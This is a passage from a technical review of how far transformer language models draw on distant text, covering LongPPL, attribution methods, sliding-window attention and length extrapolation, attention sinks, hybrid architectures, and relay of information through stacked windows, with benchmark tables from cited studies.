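An average over all tokens can hide a model's failure to use distant text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and 50 of them depend on a distant passage. Model A gives those 50 a probability of 1/2 each, and Model B, which cannot use the passage, gives them 1/20. On the other 950 tokens, A has an average negative log-probability of 2.00 and B is slightly better, at 1.88. Both models have a perplexity of 6.9 on the whole text, but on the 50 tokens that depend on the passage, A's perplexity is 2 and B's is 20.

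Fang and colleagues call perplexity on the key tokens LongPPL. They set K to 4,096, chose the tokens with a strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and then measured other models' perplexity on those tokens. Across three long-context benchmarks, the correlations with the models' scores were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 for LongPPL, compared with −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, so a perfect match would be −1.

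There is also a theoretical reason to expect small average gains. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 proof by Sharan and colleagues for texts in which the past contains limited information about the future. If the whole past contains at most I units of information about the next ℓ tokens, that is at most I/ℓ per token on average. A model that already has the last ℓ tokens can therefore gain little, on average, from earlier ones, though the gain on a few tokens could still be large.

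The contrast is a limited measure of the receptive field. With K at 4,096, a token that depends on a word 3,000 tokens back has a difference of about zero, so the test would miss every distance that Chi and colleagues reported in their gradient study. The key tokens also depend on the model that selects them, and a weaker model may use different ones. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, estimates from texts with fewer than 10 key tokens were sometimes extremely large, and the researchers dropped those texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried the method on short chains of reasoning with K at 64 and 256. The method's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

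Researchers disagree about how much averaging is to blame. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) confirms that a model can make confident mistakes on a text while its log-perplexity is arbitrarily close to zero. It also argues that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, which choosing better tokens would not fix. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that some models may seem to extrapolate well only because perplexity mainly measures the use of nearby text, much as Press and colleagues suspected of their own models.

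### Attention weights, rollout and integrated gradients

Attention weights need no extra computation, but they don't directly measure a token's influence. A weight only determines how much of a token's value enters the average. In the earlier four-token example, "its" had 20% of the weight but a value of 0, so it contributed nothing and only left less weight for the other tokens. After the first layer, each position's vector also mixes information from several tokens, so the weight on a position is not the weight on the word there.

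Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, accounts for this mixing by following attention through all the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut connection that carries a token's own vector forward, and multiplies the results together. In the earlier example of equal attention over four tokens and two layers, the last token supplied 6% of its own final vector without shortcuts, and with rollout it supplies 39%. The increase comes entirely from rollout's assumption that attention and the shortcut have equal weight, but in a real model the shortcut's strength varies. Rollout still ignores the value vectors. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that it assumes information is conserved from layer to layer.

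Integrated gradients, a 2017 method of Sundararajan and colleagues, corrects for saturation. It moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. In the earlier example σ(20x − 10) + 0.01y, the plain gradient was larger for y. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives x a score of about 1 and y a score of 0.01, matching the effect of removing each one. The method requires many gradient computations per prediction. Its scores also depend on the baseline, and the points along the line are mixtures of embeddings that do not correspond to any real text.

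Recent comparisons of attribution methods have not found a clear winner. They usually score a method by removing the tokens it ranks highest and checking how much the output changes, so removal serves as the standard. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared plain gradients with two forms of relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the tokens by passing it back through the layers. Changing the tokens that relevance propagation picked out fixed all 60 cases where a language model had failed a task. Changing those picked out by gradients fixed 96.7%, but the gradients were more spread out, with only 44% of their total on the ten highest-scoring content tokens. This spread is a small disadvantage for finding the most important token, but it could be a large one for measuring an empirical receptive field, which a long tail of small gradients can lengthen.

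*ICE* (2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on the model, the language and how tokens are removed. For one model on French text, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention 59.6%, while for another on German text attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% against 80.4%. Differences between methods were as large as 11.8% on single sentences but less than 2.1% on whole film reviews. This suggests that such tests become less informative as texts get longer, and film reviews are short compared with the texts used to study length extrapolation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares a wider range of methods, including rollout and integrated gradients, on Llama-3.1-8B, and its own new method performs best.

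Influence can also pass through text that the model has written. Suppose a model copies a number from the start of a long report into its reasoning and uses it a few words later. A direct measurement would show the later word depending only on the nearby copy. An answer can therefore depend on distant text even if the receptive field measured for single tokens is short. Walker and Ewetz multiply the influences along these chains of dependence, which improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

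### A fact stated twice

Gradients and removal can give completely different answers when a text repeats itself. Suppose a text of 2,000 tokens contains a door code twice, once 1,500 tokens back and once 50 tokens back, and the model must now write the code. A single attention head retrieves it. Each copy of the code is one token with a value of 1 and a score of 12, and the other 1,998 tokens have a value and a score of 0, so the head's output equals the total attention weight on the two copies.

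| Text given to the head | Output |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.994 |
| Without the distant copy | 0.988 |
| Without the near copy | 0.988 |
| Without either copy | 0 |
| Only the last 50 tokens | 1.000 |

Removing either copy changes the output very little, because the softmax shifts its weight to the other one, but the gradient is large for both. The derivative of the output with respect to a token's value is that token's attention weight, which is 0.497 for each copy and about 0.000003 for every other token. Counting only the gradient through the values, the cumulative normalized gradient is about 0.50 just before the distant copy and 0.998 once that copy is included. The empirical receptive field at the 99% threshold is therefore 1,500 tokens, although the last 50 are enough to produce the answer.

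The same thing happens in real models. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about long documents that stated the required fact more than once. Depending on the model, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the location listed in the benchmark, compared with 20–53% when they masked every location they had found. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions.

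Deleting one passage at a time is a standard way of tracing an answer to its source. The passage's score is the drop in the answer's log-probability when that passage is missing (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026). *Cited but Unused* (2026) used this score to judge whether a claim came from the supplied text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached only 0.54–0.67 across six models. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can often recover the same fact from another passage or from its training. *ContextCite* (2024) deletes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results, but it reached only 0.51 in the same test. Its developers had warned that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information.

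Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact the passage states, and which copy of that fact the model read. Masking one copy tests the first and masking all copies tests the second, but neither can settle the third. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that deleting a distant occurrence of a word made no difference if the word also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens, and they concluded that the Routing Transformer relied only on the most recent occurrence. But the head in the door-code example would give the same result, even though it reads both copies equally.

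## Restricting every head to a fixed window

The most direct way to limit a transformer's receptive field is windowed attention, in which each token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. Chi and colleagues define the score between the query at position m and the key at position n as

score(m, n) = qₘ · kₙ if n ≤ m < n + w, and −∞ otherwise

This is the causal mask with a second cut-off. The design is that of Longformer, a 2020 transformer for long documents.

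In the earlier example, "The dog chased its", a window of 2 lets "its" attend only to "chased" and itself. "Dog", which had 53% of the weight, no longer contributes. The two remaining scores are equal, so each token gets half the weight, and the head's output drops from 3.1 to 1.0. A window also reduces computation, and for a text of 8,192 tokens, a window of 100 cuts the number of query–key pairs from about 33.6 million under full attention to about 0.8 million.

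### How far a stack of windows can reach

"Dog" can still affect the prediction through a second layer. After the first layer, the vector at "chased" contains information from "dog", and "its" attends to "chased" in the second layer. With a third layer, "The" could also affect the prediction.

The general rule follows by induction. Suppose that after r − 1 layers the vector at each position depends on the inputs up to (r − 1)(w − 1) places back. In layer r, a token attends to vectors up to w − 1 places back, and the furthest of those depends on inputs another (r − 1)(w − 1) places back. The total is r(w − 1). After R layers, a prediction can therefore depend on

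R(w − 1) + 1

tokens, counting the latest one. *LT2* (2026) gives this proof for a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly, and Fu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models*, state the same formula, with the example that two layers with a window of 3 reach five tokens. Chi and colleagues round the theoretical receptive field (TRF) up to wR. The two counts differ by only R − 1 tokens, which is 11 in a 12-layer model.

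If the TRF is no longer than the training length, length extrapolation is guaranteed. For 12 layers and a training length of 512, Chi and colleagues' formula limits the window to 42 tokens (the exact count allows 43). A window of 40 gives a TRF of 469 tokens. If the model has no other positional encoding, it computes its prediction the same way after 8,192 tokens as after 512, using only the last 469 tokens in both cases.

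By the same argument, perplexity must stop changing once the input is longer than the theoretical receptive field (TRF), whatever the window size and even if the model predicts badly by then. A flat perplexity curve on long inputs is therefore no evidence that a windowed model predicts them well.

### Six windows and one training length

Chi and colleagues trained models with windows of 40, 80, 100, 120, 160 and 320 tokens on sequences of 512 tokens. Each model had 162 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps. They repeated the experiment on scientific papers (ArXiv) and web pages (OpenWebText2). The table gives perplexity for three evaluation lengths, along with the exact TRF and the empirical receptive field (ERF) on ArXiv.

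| Window | TRF | ERF | ArXiv, 512 | ArXiv, 1,024 | ArXiv, 8,192 | Web, 512 | Web, 1,024 | Web, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 469 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 80 | 949 | under 512 | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 100 | 1,189 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 120 | 1,429 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 | 24.0 | 137 | 137 |
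| 160 | 1,909 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 | 234 | 236 |
| 320 | 3,829 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 | 21.9 | 353 | 408 |

The result for a window of 40 only confirms the arithmetic. The results for 80 and 100 are more informative. Those models could in principle draw on 949 and 1,189 tokens, about twice what they had in training, yet their perplexity did not rise, because nearly all of the influence measured by the gradients came from the last 512 tokens.

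With a window of 120 tokens, the ERF exceeds the training length and perplexity starts to rise. The increase is modest on ArXiv, from 6.77 to 8.90, but on web text perplexity rises from 24.0 to 137. The failures get worse as the ERF grows, and with a window of 320 tokens, perplexity on ArXiv ends up 33 times as high as at the training length.

The coverage rule, under which the training length has to cover only the ERF and not the TRF, fits all six windows. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin, because the experiment tested no window between 100 and 120 and the ERFs are multiples of 256. The rule also does not predict how bad a failure will be. One window had an ERF of 768 and only a small increase on ArXiv, but did far more damage on web text.

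The models that extrapolate also predict worst at the training length. On 512 tokens of ArXiv, perplexity falls steadily from 8.27 to 6.04 as the window widens from 40 to 320. With a window of 100, the widest that extrapolates, perplexity is about 17% higher than with 320 on ArXiv and about 5% higher on web text. ALiBi, which penalises distance gradually instead of imposing a hard cut-off, had lower perplexity on ArXiv than all six windows at both 512 tokens (5.57) and 8,192 tokens (5.95).

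### Lengthening the training sequences

So far this is a correlation between two measurements on the same models, and part of it may come from measuring the ERF on inputs that were already too long for the failing models. Chi and colleagues therefore tried changing the training length. The model with a window of 160 had an ERF of 1,024 tokens and failed after training on sequences of 512 tokens. When they trained it again on sequences of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens stayed at 6.2 on ArXiv and 19.9 on web text, compared with 67.5 and 236 for the first model.

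The flat perplexity in these results proves little, because the TRF is 1,909 tokens and perplexity could not have changed beyond that. Its level matters more. At 6.2, the retrained model predicts about as well on long inputs as the first model did at 512 tokens (6.41). Because 1,024 tokens cover the ERF but only about half of the TRF, this result supports the ERF as the relevant quantity.

Retraining on 1,024 tokens is still a fairly weak test of the threshold, because many other theories of why the first model failed also predict that longer sequences would help. If the batch size and number of steps stayed the same, the retrained model was also trained on twice as much text, which could explain why its perplexity on web pages beat the first model's even at 512 tokens. A better test would train the same model on 768 tokens, where the rule predicts failure, as well as on 1,024.

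The rule also doesn't explain what goes wrong when coverage fails. The model may come to depend on the start of the text. With a window of 320, two layers can connect every position in a 512-token training sequence to the first token, but they can't do so in a 2,048-token text. Chi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but there is direct evidence of such a dependence in models trained with full attention.

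### Attention sinks

Many people who run large language models want to impose a window after training to save memory. During text generation, software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and one way to limit it is to keep only the latest entries.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) tests Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020.

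In a second test, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needs some tokens at the start of its input, but their content hardly matters.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which forces the weights of a head to add up to one. Even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them, and training turns them into what the paper calls attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often gets more than half of the attention from a token 4,095 places later, in every layer except the bottom two.

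Removing a token with attention weight a multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − a). The remaining weights grow 2.5-fold if a sink holds 60% of the weight, and tenfold if it holds 90%. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head normally adds very little to the output, but without the sink it adds a large and meaningless quantity. This happens in many heads at once.

Windowing harms some models much more than others. With a plain window of 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 17.90 for Falcon-7B and 460 for MPT-7B, compared with 12.12 and about 15 when the cache included sinks. MPT uses ALiBi, so a linear distance penalty doesn't prevent the problem. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens kept as sinks, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Keeping eight made little further difference.

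Recomputing everything from only the last 1,024 tokens also avoids the failure, because the first of those tokens is then at the start of the input and can serve as a sink. But this repeats the computation for the whole window at every step, which made it up to 22 times slower than keeping the sinks in the cache.

Xiao and colleagues also trained small models of 160 million parameters with a special token at the start of every training text. Perplexity was 18.01 when the window held that token and 1,023 recent ones. Without the special token it was 1,235, because the heads had come to put their spare weight on that token alone. An ordinary model that had lost its first tokens had a perplexity of 27.87.

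Sinks complicate the measurement of receptive fields. Deleting the first token of a long text can ruin a prediction, which the removal tests described earlier would count as influence from very far back. But replacing that token with a line break works nearly as well as keeping it, so the prediction does not depend on distant information. A window that includes the sinks preserves this dependence on the first position while removing the rest of the distant text, so it better tests what the model gets from that text.

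Another option is to replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so that losing one token leaves the other weights unchanged. Fu and colleagues trained sigmoid models with windows from the start and compared them with ordinary transformers on eight common-sense tests. The windowed models averaged 46.9% against the ordinary models' 42.9% at 340 million parameters, and 51.9% against 48.7% at 760 million. On Wikipedia text, the smaller windowed model had a higher perplexity than the ordinary model of the same size (33.3 against 31.5), while the larger one had a lower perplexity (23.4 against 25.2). Fu and colleagues also changed the positional encoding, so the gains can't be credited to the sigmoid alone.

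### Which tasks survive a short window

Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, used windows with sinks as a baseline for linear attention, a family of methods that replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Their smallest window has 64 tokens, the first 4 and the latest 60. They applied it to 11 models of 1.3 to 72 billion parameters without further training.

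On six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the windowed models kept 99.0% of their average score. On MMLU, an exam-style test given with five worked examples, they kept 93.2%. These ratios somewhat understate the loss, because they include the points a model would get by guessing. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.4% to 60.6% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%. It kept 88% of its score above that level.

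Their results for QwQ-32B look like a mistake. The model's scores with and without the window are identical to the decimal on all six tests, which suggests the software never applied the window in that run. Leaving this model out lowers the two averages only slightly, to 98.9% and 92.5%.

The results are very different when the model has to write out its answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take several steps, and HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short programs. The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the models solved.

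| Tokens attended to | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.6 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| 512 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| 256 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| 128 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 21.9 | 28.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 11.0 |

A multiple-choice answer comes immediately after the question, and much of what the model needs is either in the last few words or stored in its weights. In a written solution, each new token puts the question further back. After 60 tokens of working, the whole problem statement is outside the smallest window, including the numbers needed for the next step. The test therefore separates tasks by how far back the necessary text is when the model uses it, which a task's length or difficulty predicts poorly.

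The window needed also depends on the model. With a 512-token window, Llama-3.1-8B recovered almost all of its GSM8K score and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only 55%. Qwen could need a larger window if it writes longer solutions, but Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues don't report solution lengths.

The clearest case is a retrieval test in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a fact hidden in filler text. With full attention, the model was always right in the first version of the test. With a window of 512 tokens, it scored 100% on texts of about 500 tokens, 69% at 1,000, 34% at 2,000 and 19% at 4,000. If the fact is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, it falls inside the window about 50%, 25% and 13% of the time at the three longer lengths. The scores are a little higher, so a few of the facts may have reached the answer through intermediate tokens, but the model failed to retrieve most facts outside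 the window.

Xiao and colleagues had found an even sharper limit with a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 32K tokens. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the model answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. Yet the same method kept perplexity steady over 4 million tokens of books.

A model trained with full attention can also fail with a window because the window is unfamiliar, even if the missing tokens don't matter. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check by keeping the whole prompt and the latest few thousand tokens, and discarding only the reasoning in between. With 4,096 recent tokens, Qwen3-1.7B solved 33.9% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 34.2% under full attention. On easier mathematics problems, the scores were 91.5%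 and 91.7%. With a plain window that did not keep the prompt, performance stopped improving soon after the task statement dropped out.

For those problems, then, the distant tokens that matter are mostly the task statement. The discarded reasoning was long, since the model wrote about 19,000 tokens per competition problem under full attention. With a window of 2,048, its score fell to 27.7% and it wrote about 48,000 tokens, perhaps because it had to repeat work that had fallen outside the window.

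On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model needed at least 16,384 recent tokens to match full attention. Muennighoff and colleagues looked through its answers and suggest this is because the model would begin a function, reason in comments for thousands of tokens, and resume the function after its beginning had left the window. They expect that further training with the window would teach the model to avoid this.

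### Short windows beside layers with unlimited reach

Recent models often combine windowed layers with layers that can use the whole text. In these hybrids, the window affects extrapolation much as Chi and colleagues found, but for nearly the opposite reason.

Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, alternated windowed attention with xLSTM layers, which are recurrent and compress all preceding tokens into a fixed-size memory. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 16K-token sequences, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The longest window gave the lowest perplexity on code, 2.523 against 2.551 for the shortest. Earlier work had gone no further than such comparisons and treated window size as a trade-off between quality and computation.

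The ranking reversed on retrieval. On texts of 131K tokens, models with short windows found a single hidden fact about 30% of the time, while the model with a window of 2,048 almost never did. Averaged over several retrieval tasks and lengths, the model with the shortest window scored 16 percentage points higher than the one with the longest (89% higher in relative terms).

Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to how much the recurrent layers had to learn. With a window of 2,048, nearly everything that helps predict the next token in training is inside the window, and attention retrieves it more precisely than a compressed memory can. The recurrent layers therefore get little training in carrying information over long distances, whereas with a window of 128 they must do it constantly. A comparison with models that have no recurrent layers supports this explanation. The two kinds of model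 performed similarly with a window of 2,048 but clearly differently with a window of 128.

A short window in every layer, as in Chi and colleagues' models, helps extrapolation by keeping the model from using distant text, whereas short windows in some layers of a hybrid help by making the other layers use it. Most of a 131K-token text lies more than 16K tokens back, the length of the training sequences, so a model that finds facts there has a receptive field longer than its training length, at least for that task. Such a model still works some of the time, so coverage isn't necessary for every kind of extrapolation, though it may be enough for steady perplexity.

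Very short windows weaken performance on ordinary tasks. To avoid this, Cabannes and colleagues randomly chose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens for each training batch, then used only 2,048 for the last 10% of training. They tested the model with the long window. The results below are for models of 7 billion parameters, with the short window chosen three times out of four.

| Window in training | Perplexity on code | Average on short tasks | Average on retrieval |
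|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.291 | 48.8% | 34.8% |
| 2,048 | 2.283 | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Random, then 2,048 | 2.272 | 49.5% | 37.9% |

The random window was best on all three measures, though the differences in the first two columns are small. When Cabannes and colleagues trained models with a short fixed window and widened it only for the test, performance collapsed, as it commonly does when transformers with rotary encodings are tested at distances not seen in training. Halving the window at test time did little harm to models trained with 1,024 tokens or fewer.

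The benefit was less consistent on more realistic tests. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, random windows beat the fixed 2,048-token window by 11.8 to 11.1 with xLSTM layers. With Gated DeltaNet, a different recurrent layer, the fixed window won by 11.4 to 9.9. These scores are all low, so they are weak evidence of which design would be better in a more capable model. Long windows also harmed retrieval when the other layers used full attention, as they do in several widely used open models.

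Applying a window only at test time can help a hybrid model extrapolate beyond its training length. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studies models in which some layers use a rotary positional encoding and others use none. Restricting the rotary layers to the latest 4K tokens keeps every distance they encounter within the trained range. The layers without positional encoding still attend to the whole text, with a correction that strengthens their attention as the text gets longer. This method extrapolated further than a standard way of rescaling the rotary encoding. It also improved extrapolation in hybrids built on linear attention, where positional information is implicit, carried by gates that multiply together from token to token. In these models, the window limits how many gates are multiplied together.

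## How far information travels through stacked windows

If every layer has a window, a token outside the window can affect a prediction only through tokens in between, as "dog" reached "its" through "chased" in the two-layer example. The theoretical receptive field (TRF) is the distance information travels when every layer moves it as far as its window allows.

The TRF covers every token whose information could reach a given position. For the information to arrive in practice, a token in between has to attend to the distant token and keep the information in a vector that also represents its own word. With full attention, a question at the end of a text can draw on any earlier token directly. With stacked windows, the model processes the tokens in between before it reaches the question, so their vectors must already contain the fact needed to answer it. A sentence like "The secret code is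 X" signals that its content is worth passing on, but an unremarkable detail may never be passed on.

### The argument for one or two windows

Guangxuan Xiao argued in 2025 that stacked windows carry information only a short way. The summary in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective range at O(W), so it grows with the window size W but not with the number of layers L. *what i've been reading* (2025), a personal blog's reading notes, gives the steps of the argument.

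Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over its window, so that every visible token gets a weight of 1/W. One layer then moves influence back by a hop of 0 to W − 1 tokens, all equally likely. Let P_L(d) be the share of the final vector that comes from the token d places back after L layers. To cover a distance d, influence can make a hop of j tokens in one layer and cover the other d − j in the remaining layers:

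P_L(d) = (1/W) · Σ P_{L−1}(d − j), summed over j from 0 to W − 1

This is a repeated convolution, the same operation that produces the path counts in image networks. With a window of 2 and two layers, "its" supplies 25% of its own final vector, "chased" 50% and "dog" 25%. With three layers, the shares are 12.5%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and "The" supplies the other 12.5%. Over many layers, the distribution approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29·W·√L. Xiao takes twice that, 0.58·W·√L, as the effective range, so quadrupling the depth would only double that range.

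Real transformers also have shortcut connections, which add each token's previous vector to the layer's output. The argument treats the result as a weighted average, in which a share α comes from the token's previous vector and 1 − α from attention. It takes α to be between 0.9 and 0.99. Each hop then multiplies the influence by 1 − α, and crossing a distance d takes at least d/W hops, which gives the bound

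P_L(d) ≤ C · (1 − α)^(d/W)

where C is a constant. If we take C as 1 and ask where the influence falls to 1%, the answer is W · ln(100) / ln(1/(1 − α)). This is 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9. L doesn't appear in the formula, so adding layers would not help.

An appendix to *LT2* repeats the analysis for looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, and concludes that extra loops do not extend the range beyond about 1.5 windows. This seems to conflict with the main text, which presents looping as a way for a small window to cover long sequences, but the main text is describing the TRF, while the appendix describes how much influence from earlier tokens remains after passing through the layers.

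### Checking the argument

The problem with the formula without shortcuts is that hops add up in a causal window, because each one goes backwards or stays in place. After L layers, the influence is centred L(W − 1)/2 tokens back, and only the spread around that centre grows with √L. With 12 layers and a window of 100 tokens, the centre is 594 tokens back and the standard deviation is 100 tokens. The formula gives a range of 200 tokens, but the latest 200 tokens account for less than 0.01% of the influence.

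The square-root rule is correct for networks whose windows extend in both directions. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) applies it to image models, where hops to the left and right cancel on average and only the spread grows. The same is true of the convolutional networks Luo and colleagues studied. *LT2* includes the shift of the centre in its bell curve but omits that shift from the range it derives from the curve.

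With shortcuts, the weak point is the constant C. The bound charges a factor of 1 − α for each hop, but it ignores how many ways there are to choose the layers that make the hops. Under the same assumptions, the number of hops k follows a binomial distribution:

P(k hops) = (L choose k) · (1 − α)^k · α^(L−k)

With 100 layers and α = 0.95, the factor for ten hops is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten layers, and the other 90 layers contribute a factor of about 0.01, so exactly ten hops carry 1.7% of the influence, and ten or more carry about 3%. The average is five hops. For any given depth, the bound holds if C is large enough, but the required C grows with depth, so the range also grows with depth.

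The table gives the distance that contains 99% of the influence, as a multiple of the window size, assuming that attention is uniform and α is the same in every layer.

| Layers | Average distance, α = 0.95 | 99% of influence, α = 0.95 | 99% of influence, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Xiao's formula, any depth | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |

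The formula is nearly right for a 12-layer model but too low by a factor of four or five for a 100-layer model. Xiao's broader point still holds, since even 5.9 windows is a small part of a TRF of 100 windows.

The calculation and the original argument both assume uniform attention, but trained heads often concentrate their weight on a few tokens. A head that always attended to the far end of its window would move information W − 1 tokens per layer without diluting it. The 1% cut-off is also arbitrary. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another reader's summary of Xiao's post, points out that the smallest influence that matters depends on the task. A later layer can amplify a small component of a vector, so 1% of the influence may be enough to carry one bit of information, such as which of two names came up earlier. These formulas describe how influence spreads on average, so they can't be used to determine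 whether a model can pass on a particular fact.

### What measurements show

In their 12-layer models, Chi and colleagues measured empirical receptive fields (ERFs) of 768 tokens for a window of 120, 1,024 for a window of 160, and 1,536 for a window of 320. These ERFs are 6.4, 6.4 and 4.8 windows long, respectively. If the researchers rounded up to multiples of 256, the true ERFs for windows of 120 and 160 could be as low as 4.3 and 4.8 windows, still more than twice what the formula allows. In the calculation above, a 12-layer model has a range of 6.4 windows only if α is about 0.4.

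Those gradients come from models that were already failing on inputs of 2,048 tokens, so they may overstate the range. The models that extrapolated give only an upper limit. With a window of 100 tokens, the ERF was below 512 tokens, or 5.1 windows, which is consistent with a range of 1.5 windows.

The perplexity results are better evidence because they don't depend on gradients. With a window of 120 tokens, perplexity on web text rose from 24.0 to 137 when the input grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens. The scored tokens were the same, so only text more than 512 tokens back can have caused the change, provided that the model has no other source of positional information. That text is more than four windows away, so its information needs at least five hops to reach the prediction. If influence had faded after one or two windows, the extra text would have made almost no difference.

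Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PowerAttention*, tested the relay in a larger model, the 28-layer Qwen2-7B. They gave each token a window of about 2,300 tokens, plus a block of tokens at the start of the text to serve as attention sinks, so the TRF was about 64,000 tokens. They trained the model to find a passkey, a short code hidden in irrelevant text of up to 32K tokens. It performed well on texts of up to 12K tokens but much worse at 16K, and in 32K texts it could not find passkeys in the first 16K tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that the information decays to almost nothing after about six layers of relay.

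The PowerAttention results also suggest that the number of hops matters more than the distance. In this design, each token attends to a shorter window and to blocks of text at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any distance is a sum of powers of two, so information from 1,000 blocks back can arrive in six hops (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8). Each token could attend to the same number of others as with the sliding window, but the model could reach the whole 32K text within six layers and found passkeys throughout it.

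On books of 32K tokens, perplexity was nearly the same with the sliding window (9.97) as with PowerAttention (10.00). It was 9.42 with full attention.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the passkey could be read from the model's internal vectors. They placed one of six words a tenth of the way into a 16K text, more than six windows from the end. For every layer and every block of 256 tokens, they trained a simple classifier to identify the word from the vectors. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. At the end of the text, in the last layer, the classifier was right 100% of the time with full attention and 48% with the sliding window. So the relay carries some information across more than six windows, even in a model trained without a window, though it often fails.

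In the model with full attention, the passkey information also spread forward gradually from layer to layer, although any token could have attended to the passkey directly. Ordinary transformers therefore also relay information between tokens, and a window makes the model depend on these relays.

### Retrieving a code after the cache has dropped it

A relay matters in practice when a model generates text with a fixed-size KV cache that drops its oldest entry as each new token arrives. The model computed the remaining entries while it could still attend to the dropped token, so they may contain information about it.

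*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tests this on five open models with a cache of 512 tokens and no further training. Each prompt contains a secret code, then filler, then a question asking for the code. The test compares the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The prompt does not list the answers, because that would put the code back into the cache.

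The experiment ran each prompt in three ways. The rolling cache keeps the latest 512 entries as the model originally computed them. The "last window" control computes everything afresh from only the last 512 tokens, so the new entries contain no information from earlier text. The "full prompt" control gives the model the whole text to check that it can do the task, and accuracy in this condition was high throughout.

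The rolling cache drops its oldest entry only after the model has processed the new token, so a code one place outside the last 512 tokens is still readable at the final step. All five models scored 100% in that position with the rolling cache and averaged 24.4% with the last window. When the code is two or more places outside, the final token cannot read it directly, so any success must come from a relay.

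The table gives percent accuracy with the rolling cache. The phrase before the code is "The secret code is:" in the first results column and longer in the next two. The last column is for a harder test, described below.

| Model | 2 places outside | 2 outside, longer phrase | 10 outside, longer phrase | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | 30 | near 25 | near 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 35 | near 25 | near 25 |
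| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 | near 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 | 62.9 |

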